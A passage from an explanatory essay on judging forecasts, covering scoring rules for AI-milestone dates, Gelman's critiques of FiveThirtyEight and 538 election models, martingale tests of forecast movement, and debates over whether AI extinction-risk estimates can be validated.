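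| Not yet by the end of 2028 | 20% | 70% | 3.5 to 1 for B |
| Arrives in 2027 | 30% | 10% | 3 to 1 for A |
| Arrives in 2028 | 20% | 15% | 1.3 to 1 for A |

The last row shows why an early lead means little. If the milestone arrives in 2028, B will have led for two years but still finish slightly behind. A forecaster who said "never" would lead every year until the event happened and then get a log score of minus infinity.

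Scoring year by year gives the same total as scoring the whole period at once. If the event doesn't arrive in 2026, A's remaining probability is 70%, so A's chance of arrival in 2027 becomes 30/70, or 43%. A's yearly probabilities for "not yet" are then 0.70 and 0.57, which multiply to 0.40, as in the table. Yearly scoring has the advantage of letting forecasters revise. The scorer records each forecaster's current probability every January and uses it for the coming year, so forecasters get credit for learning from new evidence. The yearly scores still concern one event, so a scorer shouldn't count them as independent outcomes.

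A similar method works for squared errors. The scorer treats "by the end of 2026", "by the end of 2027" and "by the end of 2028" as separate yes-or-no questions and adds the Brier scores for the deadlines that have passed. The total is the CRPS for a date, cut off at the present. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, A's total is 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.09 and B's is 0.0025 + 0.0225 + 0.09, or about 0.12.

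Three forecasters who write for the group that published *AI 2027* have given dates that can be scored this way. They define an "Automated Coder" as an AI that the leading AI company would keep using even if it had to give up all its human programmers. The dates below come from Lifland and colleagues in August 2026, and the last column assumes that the probability rises evenly between those dates.

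| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Implied chance by January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 53% |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 30% |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 19% |

If no Automated Coder exists by January 2028, the evidence will favour Lifland over Kokotajlo by 81 to 47, or 1.7 to 1. If one does exist, the evidence will favour Kokotajlo by 53 to 19, or 2.8 to 1.

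These forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. If the companies deliberately slow down, a quiet year would be no evidence for Lifland's later dates, and the scorer should annul the comparison for that period. The forecasts also change often. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August the median was November 2027. A scorer needs a dated copy of each version to score the earlier forecasts as well as the latest.

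### Whether benchmarks track larger milestones

Many people want to use forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks and revenue to decide whom to trust about general AI. That works only if those measures track the arrival of general AI. A forecaster can predict benchmarks and revenue well and still be poor at predicting general AI, just as someone who forecasts individual states accurately can misjudge the presidential race.

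In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. Their average scores were −0.014 and +0.059 respectively, where higher is better, and the gap could easily be chance. AI Futures Project notes that one might "naively" conclude that human-level AI is on track for 2030, because the group was about right on benchmarks and its median date was 2030. But participants with later dates were about as accurate, so the benchmark results don't show which date to believe.

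One reason is that people who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that general AI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is over how much benchmark scores indicate progress towards it. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many projects at once. A forecaster could predict every RE-Bench score exactly and still be wrong by ten years about when AI will do that research unaided.

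A scorer can narrow the gap by choosing quantities closer to the milestone. For the automation of AI research, the share of research tasks that companies give to AI is closer than a test score, though outsiders find it harder to check. Asking forecasters in advance how much each result would change their estimate for the milestone also helps. If two people say that a RE-Bench score of 1.13 would not change their dates, their accuracy in forecasting RE-Bench is no evidence about those dates.

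The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use questions from its 2022 tournament that settle in 2030 to test whether the people who were most accurate over the first few years stay accurate over eight. It also plans to test whether their views about the risk of human extinction differ from those of the other forecasters.

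## Checking a forecast before the outcome is known

Forecasts can be scored only after the event, so scores can't help a reader choose between two election models in October or judge a forecast about AI in 2040. But a reader can find faults in a forecast before the outcome is known. Its probabilities may be inconsistent with each other, it may change over time in ways a sound forecast wouldn't, or it may rest on a weak assumption.

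### Probabilities that have to fit together

In 2020 FiveThirtyEight simulated the presidential election 40,000 times and let anyone download the resulting maps. Andrew Gelman analysed them that October in *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020). He and his colleagues had already noticed some strange results. In one map, Biden won every state except New Jersey. Trump won the presidency in only 60% of the simulations where he won California, although California is so Democratic that he could hardly win it without a national landslide.

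With the full set of maps, Gelman could pick out those with a surprising result in one state and see what happened elsewhere:

| State where Trump has a surprise | Other state | Trump's chance there if he wins the first state | Trump's chance there if he loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Alaska | 58% | 80% |
| New Jersey | Pennsylvania | 39% | 13% |
| Washington | Mississippi | 31% | 90% |
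| Wisconsin | Pennsylvania | 61% | 6% |

Only the last row looks sensible. Trump would probably win New Jersey only if the polls were badly wrong everywhere or the whole country had swung towards him. Either would make him more likely to win Alaska, yet in the model his chance there fell by 22 points.

The forecast's probabilities are consistent with each other. Trump had a 1% chance of winning New Jersey, and his chance of winning Alaska was 58% if he won New Jersey and 80% if he lost it. Weighting those two figures by 1% and 99% gives his overall 80% chance in Alaska. Probabilities counted from a single set of simulated maps always add up this way. Gelman objected that it was implausible for a win in New Jersey to lower Trump's chance in Alaska.

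Gelman's first explanation was that FiveThirtyEight had added a separate random error to each state, with wide tails, meaning that very large misses were more common than on a bell curve. Trump could then win California because of an error that had no bearing on the rest of the country. After studying the maps, Gelman decided this was only part of the explanation. The correlations between many pairs of states were also too low, and some were negative, such as the −0.42 between Washington and Mississippi.

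Low correlations between states' errors can also produce wide tails in each state's forecast. Suppose there are fifty states of equal size, and a forecaster wants the national vote share to have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the states' errors have a correlation of 0.8, each state needs a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. If the correlation is 0.3, the errors cancel more in the national average, so each state needs about 5.4 points. A candidate expected to get 38% of the vote in a state would then win it about once in 80 elections instead of once in 6,000. This may be why FiveThirtyEight gave Biden a 2% chance in Alabama.

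Nate Silver, who ran the model, replied that the correlations came from detailed data and that the complaints were "more debatable than wrong". A commenter on Gelman's post offered a better defence. National swings are limited in size, so if a candidate wins a state that should be far out of reach, the cause may well be something peculiar to that state. That could justify a weak link between New Jersey and Alaska, but it doesn't explain why winning one should make winning the other less likely. The election couldn't settle the argument, because Trump lost New Jersey, California and Washington.

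### Coherence in AI forecasts

Forecasts about AI rarely come with 40,000 simulations, but a reader can still compare the numbers a person gives. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at one in a million. They add that the risk would rise to one in a thousand if AI systems began copying themselves across the internet, and they give that a 1% chance. The route through self-copying alone then contributes

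0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. That is ten times the total they stated, before counting any other route to catastrophe. They have to raise the total to at least one in 100,000, cut the 1% to 0.1% or less, or cut the one in a thousand to one in 10,000 or less.

The forecast's exact wording is worth checking before this is called a mistake, because the one in a million might be the risk if self-copying never happens. In that case the three numbers are compatible, but the overall risk is about 1.1 in 100,000, and that is the figure to quote.

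A question's wording can also make a forecast look incoherent. The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave a 2% chance by 2027 and 40% by 2030 for a Millennium Prize problem. The jump looks odd unless the reader knows that the Clay Mathematics Institute waits two years before awarding the prize.

Gelman's method of starting from a surprising result works for AI forecasts too. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will replace all human programmers by 2030. We can ask them to forecast AI companies' revenue if that happens. If they give the same revenue forecast as before, they have made the New Jersey mistake of treating an enormous change as an isolated event.

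### How much a forecast should move

In a sound forecast, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to hold later. This is called the martingale property. If you expect your forecast next month to be 70% on average, your forecast today should be 70%.

Polls sometimes move in a direction that people expect, and a good forecast allows for that movement in advance. Gelman and colleagues point out that a good forecast made in July 1988 would already have allowed for the expected shift in the polls from Michael Dukakis to George Bush.

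Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, made the argument in financial terms in *Election Predictions as Martingales* (2017). He treated a forecast as the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the candidate wins. If a site's forecast is 60% today and everyone can tell that it will be about 70% in September, a trader could buy tickets from the site at 60 cents and sell them back at about 70. To prevent this, a forecaster has to allow for future swings in advance, which means keeping the probability close to 50% while opinion could still change a great deal before the vote. Taleb argued that popular forecasts of the 2016 election swung too much to meet this standard.

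A reply, *Election predictions are arbitrage-free* (2019), argues that under mild assumptions about what forecasters know, all such forecasts meet the standard, and that Taleb's rule of thumb is false. A volatile forecast isn't necessarily faulty, since the forecaster may have received a lot of surprising news. But we can still say how much movement to expect on average.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement by squaring each change in a forecast and adding up the squares. If the forecast starts at p and ends at 1 or 0 when the result is known, then

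expected total squared movement = p(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the variance of the outcome. Under the martingale property, successive changes in the forecast are uncorrelated, because if an early rise made a later fall likely, the forecast should not have risen so far. The variances of uncorrelated changes add, so the average squared changes must sum to the variance of the outcome.

For a forecast that starts at 50%, the expected total of its squared changes is 0.25. Suppose it rises to 70% in September and stays there until the vote. If the candidate wins, the total is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. If the candidate loses, it is 0.2² + 0.7² = 0.53. If the 70% forecast is right, the candidate wins 70% of the time and loses 30%, so the average total is 0.25.

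Now take a forecast that goes from 50% to 90%, falls to 10%, and ends at 100% when the candidate wins:

0.4² + 0.8² + 0.9² = 0.16 + 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.61

The total of 1.61 is more than six times the expected total, but it is weaker evidence of a bad forecaster than it seems. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% will exceed a total of 2.07 less than 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true limit is about 1.31. The total is therefore suspicious, but below the proven limit. Half of it comes from the last step, when a candidate given a 10% chance won. If that candidate had lost, the total would have been 0.81.

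With dozens of sites and several elections, a few honest forecasts will exceed any 5% limit on volatility, and people will notice those. Forecasters also react to the same polls, so several volatile forecasts in one year may reflect a single surprising campaign.

Pooling many questions gives a much better test. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20% too much, and people whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to do the same on others, which suggests a habit. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount during sports events, after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise. The test can't detect a single forecast that moves too little, because a rational forecaster may learn the answer in many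 tiny steps.

The same logic limits how often particular swings should happen. Gelman wrote in *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) that a fall from 90% to 10% should be very unlikely. Only 10% of candidates given a 90% chance should lose. Of those whose chances later fall to 10%, nine in ten should lose. So at most one in nine of the candidates at 90% should ever fall to 10%.

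### The quarrel over 538's 2024 model

On 27 June 2024 Joe Biden performed badly in a debate with Donald Trump, and the polls moved against him. The financial news service MNI (2024) reported on 2 July that Nate Silver's model and *The Economist*'s both gave Trump about a 73% chance of winning. 538 (formerly FiveThirtyEight), then run by G. Elliott Morris, gave the two candidates about even chances. By 18 July 538 had raised Biden's chance to 53%, although its polling average had moved 2 points towards Trump since the debate.

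People used the forecast in the argument over whether Biden should withdraw. Tani (2024) reported in *The only place Biden is winning* that Ron Klain, Biden's former chief of staff, had posted a screenshot of the forecast to mock those who said Biden had no path to victory.

In *Why I don't buy 538's new election model*, Silver complained that the model barely responded to polls. He estimated that it gave about 85% of the weight to fundamentals, while his own model gave them 30%. Yet 538's charts showed the fundamentals as less certain than the polls, and a forecaster combining two estimates should normally give more weight to the more certain one. In Wisconsin, the published forecast was better for Biden than either the polls or the fundamentals.

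| Forecast | Polls | Fundamentals | 538's published forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| National vote, 18 July | Trump by 1.9 | Biden by 3.3 | Biden by 2.6 |
| Wisconsin, 18 July | Trump by 2.7 | Biden by 0.2 | Biden by 1.3 |
| Pennsylvania, 21 July | Trump by 3.9 | Biden by 1.0 | Trump by 0.3 |

ABC News, which owned 538, let Tani quote only an unnamed "well-placed source". The source said the model gave more weight to incumbency and less to early polls than rival models did, and that early polls had historically moved by 7 or 8 points between July and the election. The team had tried several models and chosen the one that did best on past elections.

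Biden withdrew on 21 July 2024, so nobody could score any of these forecasts against a result. But in August, 538 explained in *How 538 is adjusting our election model for Harris versus Trump* (2024) that its old model had relied on the fundamentals more than intended. For Pennsylvania on 21 July, polls should have had about 74% of the weight, which gives Trump a lead of 2.6 points instead of the published 0.3. The model estimated future changes in opinion for every state and party at once, and it had so little information about those changes that its estimates drifted back towards the fundamentals.

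The new version calculated a polls forecast and a fundamentals forecast separately, then averaged them with stated weights. Polls had 81% of the weight 69 days before the vote and 98.5% on election day. The team also ran the new model for every day of the campaign so far to see whether its forecast responded sensibly to new polls. Morris's team had run the old model on past elections and found nothing wrong. The fault became obvious only in July, when the polls and fundamentals disagreed.

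Silver was right about the weights, but the two sides also disagreed about how much opinion could still change. *polling averages and political forecasts* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, distinguishes three things a forecaster has to connect: the current polls, the polls on the eve of the election, and the result. Anyone who turns a poll average directly into a forecast assumes that all three are the same.

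Suppose Trump leads by 3 points in the states that matter, and the error in final polls has a standard deviation of 4 points. If opinion can't change before the vote, his chance of winning is 77%. If opinion drifts with a standard deviation of 3 points, his chance is 73%, and if the standard deviation is 8 points, as in some older elections, it is 63%. Silver thought large drifts were now unlikely because few voters change sides. Morris's allowance for them was defensible, but even a standard deviation of 8 points leaves Trump well ahead, so the fundamentals must account for most of the gap between 63% and an even race.

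The forecasters also had to decide which facts the model should take into account. None of these models used the debate itself as an input, so it could affect them only through the polls. MNI quoted 538 as saying that new economic data had helped Biden and offset some of Trump's gains. Silver wrote on 1 July that Biden's number in his model would more likely than not fall further, because the model was treating a drop that the debate had almost certainly caused as possible random noise. In *The broken leg problem*, Silver (2024) added that Biden's real position was probably worse than the model's figure. The title refers to an old example in psychology, in which a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema but you know that they have just broken a leg.

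Silver was open about this, but a forecaster who expects his published number to fall doesn't believe it. The martingale property applies to what he believes, so readers should have used his lower, unstated figure. Slate, meanwhile, ran a headline predicting that 538's tie would "self-destruct" within about two months, as polls gained weight in the model. If that had been certain, the forecast should already have been lower. Gelman replied that it would fall only if the polls stayed where they were, and 538 meant its forecast to allow for the chance that they wouldn't.

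### How AI dates have moved

The pattern of changes in forecasts of general AI matters more than the number of changes. These forecasts change often, and critics sometimes take this as a sign that the forecasters don't know what they are doing.

| Forecast | Earliest figure | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 2028 (in October 2022) | October 2025, then September 2027 |
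| Metaculus, fuller general AI | 2040 (in October 2022) | November 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Late 2029 (in early 2026) | Mid-2028 (in April 2026), then November 2027 (in August 2026) |

The forecast on the fuller Metaculus question has moved about ten years earlier in four years, while the forecast on the weak one moved earlier and then later. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025, their median dates for general AI were somewhat later than 2027. If general AI and the Automated Coder are close enough to compare, Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier, which doesn't look like a predictable drift in one direction. Two revisions in a row towards earlier dates, as in 2026, are weak evidence of drift, because two random revisions will go in the same direction half the time.

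The movement test doesn't work on forecasts of dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that you can't set a limit on how much an expected value can move without knowing how widely the outcomes could vary. Unlike a probability, which can only end at 0 or 1, an arrival date could be next year or centuries away. They also note that their test is poor at detecting a steady drift in one direction and that other tests do this better.

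Forecast dates can also reasonably move later because the event hasn't happened yet. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving in 2026, 30% in 2027, 20% in 2028, and 20% later or never. The median date is the end of August 2027. If the milestone doesn't arrive in 2026, the median moves to the end of March 2028, even though the forecaster's view hasn't changed. Someone who gives an event about a 7% chance each year, if it hasn't already happened, will say "ten years away" every January until it does. This repetition isn't a mistake in itself, though people sometimes mock AI researchers for it.

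To avoid the problem, a checker can convert each version of the forecast into a probability for one fixed date. Kokotajlo's August figures imply about a 53% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2028. Suppose his earlier figures implied 25% in early 2026 and 40% in April. His total squared movement would be 0.15² + 0.13², or about 0.04. A forecast that starts at 25% is expected to total about 0.19 by the time the result is known, so he would have changed his forecast no more than a careful forecaster might.

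Another useful check is to ask forecasters which way they expect their next revision to go. Anyone who expects to move their date earlier again should do so now. The same question is a fair test for sceptics who have had to raise their forecasts of benchmark scores every year.

A similar check works on market prices, such as the P versus NP bet that jumped from 5% to over 50% after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If 5% prices are sound, at most one in ten bets that start at 5% should ever reach 50%, because half of those that do should win. One such jump is consistent with sound prices, but jumps in several similar AI markets would suggest that the starting prices were too low.

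### Inspecting the assumptions

The third check is to examine how a forecaster arrived at the number. Gelman gives two reasons to compare a model's results with one's expectations, though he concedes that this may seem silly, since we wouldn't need a model if we already knew what to expect. First, a model has to forecast fifty correlated state results at once, which is hard to get right. Second, it has to update as polls arrive, so its builders need to check how its forecast will change as well as what it is today.

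In 2020 the check improved *The Economist*'s election model, which Gelman worked on. A few weeks after its launch, the model gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the national vote. Gelman and colleagues thought this was too high, looked for the reason, and found bugs and correlations between states that had been set too low. Fixing these problems lowered the figure only to 98%, but the search improved the model's other forecasts.

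The reader's expectations can be wrong too. In August 2020 FiveThirtyEight's 95% interval for Florida ran from Biden winning by 18 points to Trump winning by 14, and *The Economist*'s ran from Biden winning by 16 to Trump winning by 6. Gelman thought the wider interval was implausible. But *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast* reports that when Morris ran *The Economist*'s model on the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections, nearly 10% of state results fell outside its 95% intervals. That is about 15 results out of 150, when there should have been seven or eight.

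A later post on Gelman's blog, *some challenges with existing election forecasting methods* (2023), describes the *Economist* forecast as overconfident and FiveThirtyEight's approach as free of that bias. Gelman's criticism of FiveThirtyEight's correlations still seems sound, but finding that fault couldn't show which model gave the better probability of a Biden win.

How much an assumption matters can also change during a campaign. When Biden's chance was about 85%, Gelman's team tried replacing bell-curve errors with wider-tailed ones. This made little difference, so they kept the bell curve. In *Concerns with our Economist election forecast*, written after Biden's chance had reached 95%, the choice mattered much more because Trump's remaining chance depended on rare, large errors.

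Checking forecasts against expectations prevents some blunders but makes agreement between models less informative. Gelman notes in *The election is coming* that forecasters adjust their models when a result looks implausible, so their forecasts all tend to stay near what pundits and betting markets expect.

In an AI forecast, the first assumption to check is often a condition attached to the probability. Kokotajlo's 53% forecast for an Automated Coder before 2028 assumes that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can. If there is a 20% chance that governments or companies slow development enough to prevent one by then, the unconditional probability is about 42%. A newspaper that quotes the 53% without the condition therefore misreports his forecast.

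The 2024 quarrel also suggests asking what evidence would change the forecast. Some people expected AI to score about 30% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. If their date for general AI didn't move at all, they may think such benchmarks reveal little about general AI, in which case they should have said so beforehand. They may also have failed to update, or two pieces of evidence may have cancelled out, as with the 538 model. Asking how each piece of evidence affected the date can help distinguish these explanations.

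People can inspect a forecast only if the forecaster publishes enough detail. FiveThirtyEight kept its code secret, so Gelman could only guess at the cause of the odd results until he learned of the simulation file. Many AI forecasts are a single number given in an interview, which leaves little to inspect.

### Why forecasters shade their numbers

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but a small departure barely changes that score. A forecaster who believes 85% and says 75% worsens their expected Brier score by (0.85 − 0.75)², or 0.01. If the favourite then loses, they can say they gave the upset a one-in-four chance instead of about one in seven. Because miscalibration in presidential forecasts takes decades to detect, a forecaster has very little to lose by shading the probability this way.

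Gelman and colleagues describe pressures toward both overconfidence and underconfidence. A failed bold forecast tends to hurt a forecaster's reputation more than a successful one helps it, so cautious forecasters widen their intervals. If their 50% intervals really have a 70% chance of containing the result, they will appear to succeed most of the time. Silver described his choices about extreme outcomes as "fairly conservative". FiveThirtyEight's record fits this description, since political events it gave a 20% chance happened about 14% of the time and those it gave an 80% chance happened about 88% of the time. These figures come from only a few election years.

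Other pressures favour overconfidence. Readers want to know who will win, and Gelman and colleagues think forecasters face an incentive similar to that of a mechanic, who will get more work by confidently naming a fault than by admitting to being unsure. In 2016 the neuroscientist Sam Wang gave Hillary Clinton a 98% chance, while the cartoonist Scott Adams gave 98% to a Trump landslide. Trump won but lost the popular vote, so both were wrong, yet both kept their audiences. News sites also want something new to report each day, whereas a good forecast should usually change little.

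Economic research that Gelman and colleagues summarise finds that competing forecasters move towards the consensus when they want to protect a reputation for accuracy, but exaggerate whatever sets them apart when only the best forecast wins a prize. In *Reasonable bounds on presidential election outcomes*, Morris (2020) admitted he had "a pretty strong incentive to disagree with Nate". At the time, Nate Silver's FiveThirtyEight gave Biden a 72% chance of winning, and Morris's model for *The Economist* gave him a chance of between 80% and 90%.

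Gelman suspects that a forecast's caution depends on the institution as well as the forecaster. He points out in *My comments on Nate Silver’s comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024) that FiveThirtyEight was the cautious forecaster in both 2020 and 2024, under different management. Morris's forecasts became wider after he moved there, and Silver's became narrower after he left. In 2024 Silver criticised FiveThirtyEight for a Pennsylvania interval 35 points wide, though his own Florida interval in August 2020 was 32 points wide. Gelman calls the idea offbeat, and the evidence comes from only two elections. That evidence is weaker still because FiveThirtyEight has since found that an unintended effect in its model partly explains why its 2024 forecast was so close to 50%.

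### Pressures on AI forecasters

AI companies have reasons to predict rapid progress, since such predictions attract investors and staff. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel mostly expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. This could be because the companies were exaggerating, but it could also be because they knew more, and progress on several benchmarks has since been far faster than the panel expected. Companies have conflicting incentives when they forecast danger. Playing down the risks may lead to fewer regulations, while emphasising them may make a company look responsible and its product sound powerful.

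Advocates who warn about AI get more attention for early dates and high risks. Their main restraint is that a group that says 2027 will face questions in 2028, unlike one that says "within decades". The title of *AI 2027* gives its authors' most likely year, though their median dates were later. A scenario has to be set in some year, but an earlier one makes a more striking story.

Sceptics have their own incentives. Academics can lose standing by predicting something that sounds like science fiction, so a low probability feels safe, especially when their colleagues give one too. Well-known sceptics also have audiences that expect scepticism, and conceding a point may hurt them more than updating slowly.

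One way to look for these effects is to compare what the same person tells different audiences. If a company's chief executive tells investors that AI will do most office work by 2028 and tells legislators that large job losses are unlikely, the executive needs to explain how both can be true. Another way is to check whether a forecaster's revisions over several years always go in the direction that suits the forecaster.

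A critic's incentives don't show whether a forecast has an error, or how large it is. Silver began his criticism of 538 by saying that he published a competing product and was "not a fan" of Morris. About six weeks later, 538 conceded that its model had relied too heavily on the fundamentals.

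## Judging forecasts of rare or unobservable catastrophes

Coherence checks can show that a forecast of human extinction contradicts the forecaster's other numbers. But coherent forecasts still range from one in a million to one in five, and the outcome won't be known in time to choose between them. People usually judge such forecasts by the forecaster's record on other questions instead. Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticized Metaculus's parity question, argue that this method fails for AI.

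### The case that nobody can show skill

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor begin by arguing that a government must justify its restrictions to the people it restricts. If it bans the open release of AI models because a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 10%, it has to be able to explain the 10%. They identify three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and reject all three for AI extinction.

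A forecaster can support an estimate with past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and statisticians call such a set of comparable cases a reference class. Choosing one always takes judgment, but the choice matters little for car insurance, where a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. It matters more for a question such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone, which a forecaster could compare with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

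A forecaster can also rely on a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how quickly impacts become rarer as they get larger. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. They can therefore put a probability on a catastrophe that nobody has recorded. No similar theory exists for technology and politics.

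Even a large dataset can give unreliable estimates when extrapolated far beyond the events it records. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously. Extinction would be about ten million times deadlier than the worst attack in the data, and a slight bend in the curve could make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

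That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, backed by a record. Narayanan and Kapoor see three obstacles to using one:

- **No comparable questions.** Someone who calls elections well and then announces that aliens will land within a year has not made the landing more believable. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the same objection, since nobody has a set of comparable forecasts for checking calibration on AI extinction.
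- **A low base rate.** People who exaggerate tiny risks lose so little by it that their records hardly suffer.
- **A long horizon.** Forecasts for 2100 take too long to score.

### Replies to the argument

People who defend these forecasts usually accept that the numbers are rough, but object that the alternative is a vaguer forecast in words. Narayanan and Kapoor call for policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader fairly asked under their essay how they could know that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. Their general advice, to choose policies that work across a range of risks, requires a range rather than a single number, and a range that stops at 1% will favour different policies from one that reaches 20%.

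Another reply is that forecasts of unique events have been useful. In December 2021, Metaculus opened a question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The community's forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing articles saying there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast gave readers a single figure to follow while the news was contradictory. But evidence about troop movements arrived every week, and the question was settled within months, so this example is a poor guide to forecasts for 2100.

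Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, defends tracking estimates of extinction risk even if they are wrong. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he compares this to the surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have run since the 1960s. People who disagree about policy can refer to the published probabilities and see how they change. But economists soon learn what inflation was and can check the forecasts against it, while a survey of extinction risk can only track how opinions change, because there is no similar outcome to check them against.

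In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) largely accept the point about past cases. They argue that analysts can't give probabilities to disasters they haven't thought of, and tend to infer future dangers only from past ones. The paper therefore proposes writing and refining catastrophe scenarios before estimating their probabilities. This could fill gaps in a list of dangers, but it doesn't show whose probabilities to believe.

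Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* applies the "optimizer's curse" to rankings of dangers. This is the tendency for the top item in a list of uncertain estimates to be there partly because it was overestimated. Suppose ten dangers all carry the same risk, and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The highest estimate will typically be about 35 times too high. This is a reason to distrust the top estimate in a list, but not an estimate made for AI alone.

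Their claim about scoring is weaker. They say that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end, because the log score penalises a 0% forecast without limit if the event happens. But a proper score rewards reporting the average. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or 10% should say about 5%. That is much closer to the higher figure, but it doesn't exaggerate the risk, because it is the probability the forecaster's beliefs imply.

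### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor support their point about low base rates with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. They estimate that it would take about 100 million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better average log score than G, and about a trillion for a better average Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect G's exaggeration.

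Real people make G's mistake. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so the friend's answer is about 700 times too high.

The numbers in the thought experiment are enormous because it assumes that F and G forecast different events. Each average score then depends partly on whether that forecaster's events turned out to be surprising, and this luck affects the scores far more than a tiny difference in skill does. If F and G answer the same questions instead, they will state the same probability and get the same score on 99 questions in 100, so the luck cancels out.

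The calculation that follows is not in the essay. It keeps everything else in the thought experiment and gives both forecasters the same questions. Let ε be G's floor of 0.01, and let p be a true probability below it. F's log score minus G's is

ln(p/ε) if the event happens

ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) if it does not

For an event with a true chance of one in 1,000, F gains 0.009 if it doesn't happen and loses 2.30 if it does, which is an average gain of 0.0067.

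Averaged over all values of p between 0 and ε, F's gain is ε/4 per question, and the variance of the gain is also about ε/4. Only a fraction ε of the questions fall in this range, so both figures are about ε²/4, or 0.000025, across all questions. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected gain is 1.645 standard errors above zero:

number of questions = 1.645² × variance / (average gain)²

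= 2.71 × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)²

= 10.8/ε²

With ε at 0.01, that is about 108,000 questions instead of 100 million. If the scorer asks only about events with true probabilities below 1%, the answer falls to 10.8/ε, or about 1,100. The same method works for the Brier score:

| Questions | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G (the essay's estimate) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different for F and G, worked out in full | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
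| The same for both, probabilities from 0 to 1 | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| The same for both, all probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The figures in the last two rows are too low because they don't account for F's losses being rare but large. Correcting for this raises them by a quarter to a third. For the log score, the last row becomes about 1,400 questions, and about seven of the events would happen.

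Gross exaggeration shows up sooner. If someone gives 1% to events that really have a one-in-a-million chance, then after about 300 such questions pass without an event, the evidence will favor the one-in-a-million forecast over theirs by 20 to 1. A forecasting tournament could collect several hundred such questions, so the essay is wrong that systematic overestimation of rare events is undetectable.

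Two parts of the objection still hold. The first is that rare disasters are not independent, since one war or financial crash can cause several of them. By the formula for the effective number of outcomes, even a correlation of 0.001 between events would make an unlimited number of questions only as informative as 1,000 independent ones. Spreading the questions over many subjects and years would help, but slowly.

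The second problem is that better calibration on some subjects may not transfer to others. Suppose G learns from 1,400 results and stops exaggerating the chances of bank failures, epidemics and coups. G's forecasts of AI extinction may still be far too high or too low, because none of those results involved AI escaping human control. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends mainly on the lack of comparable questions, and less on the arithmetic of low probabilities than they suggest.

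### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

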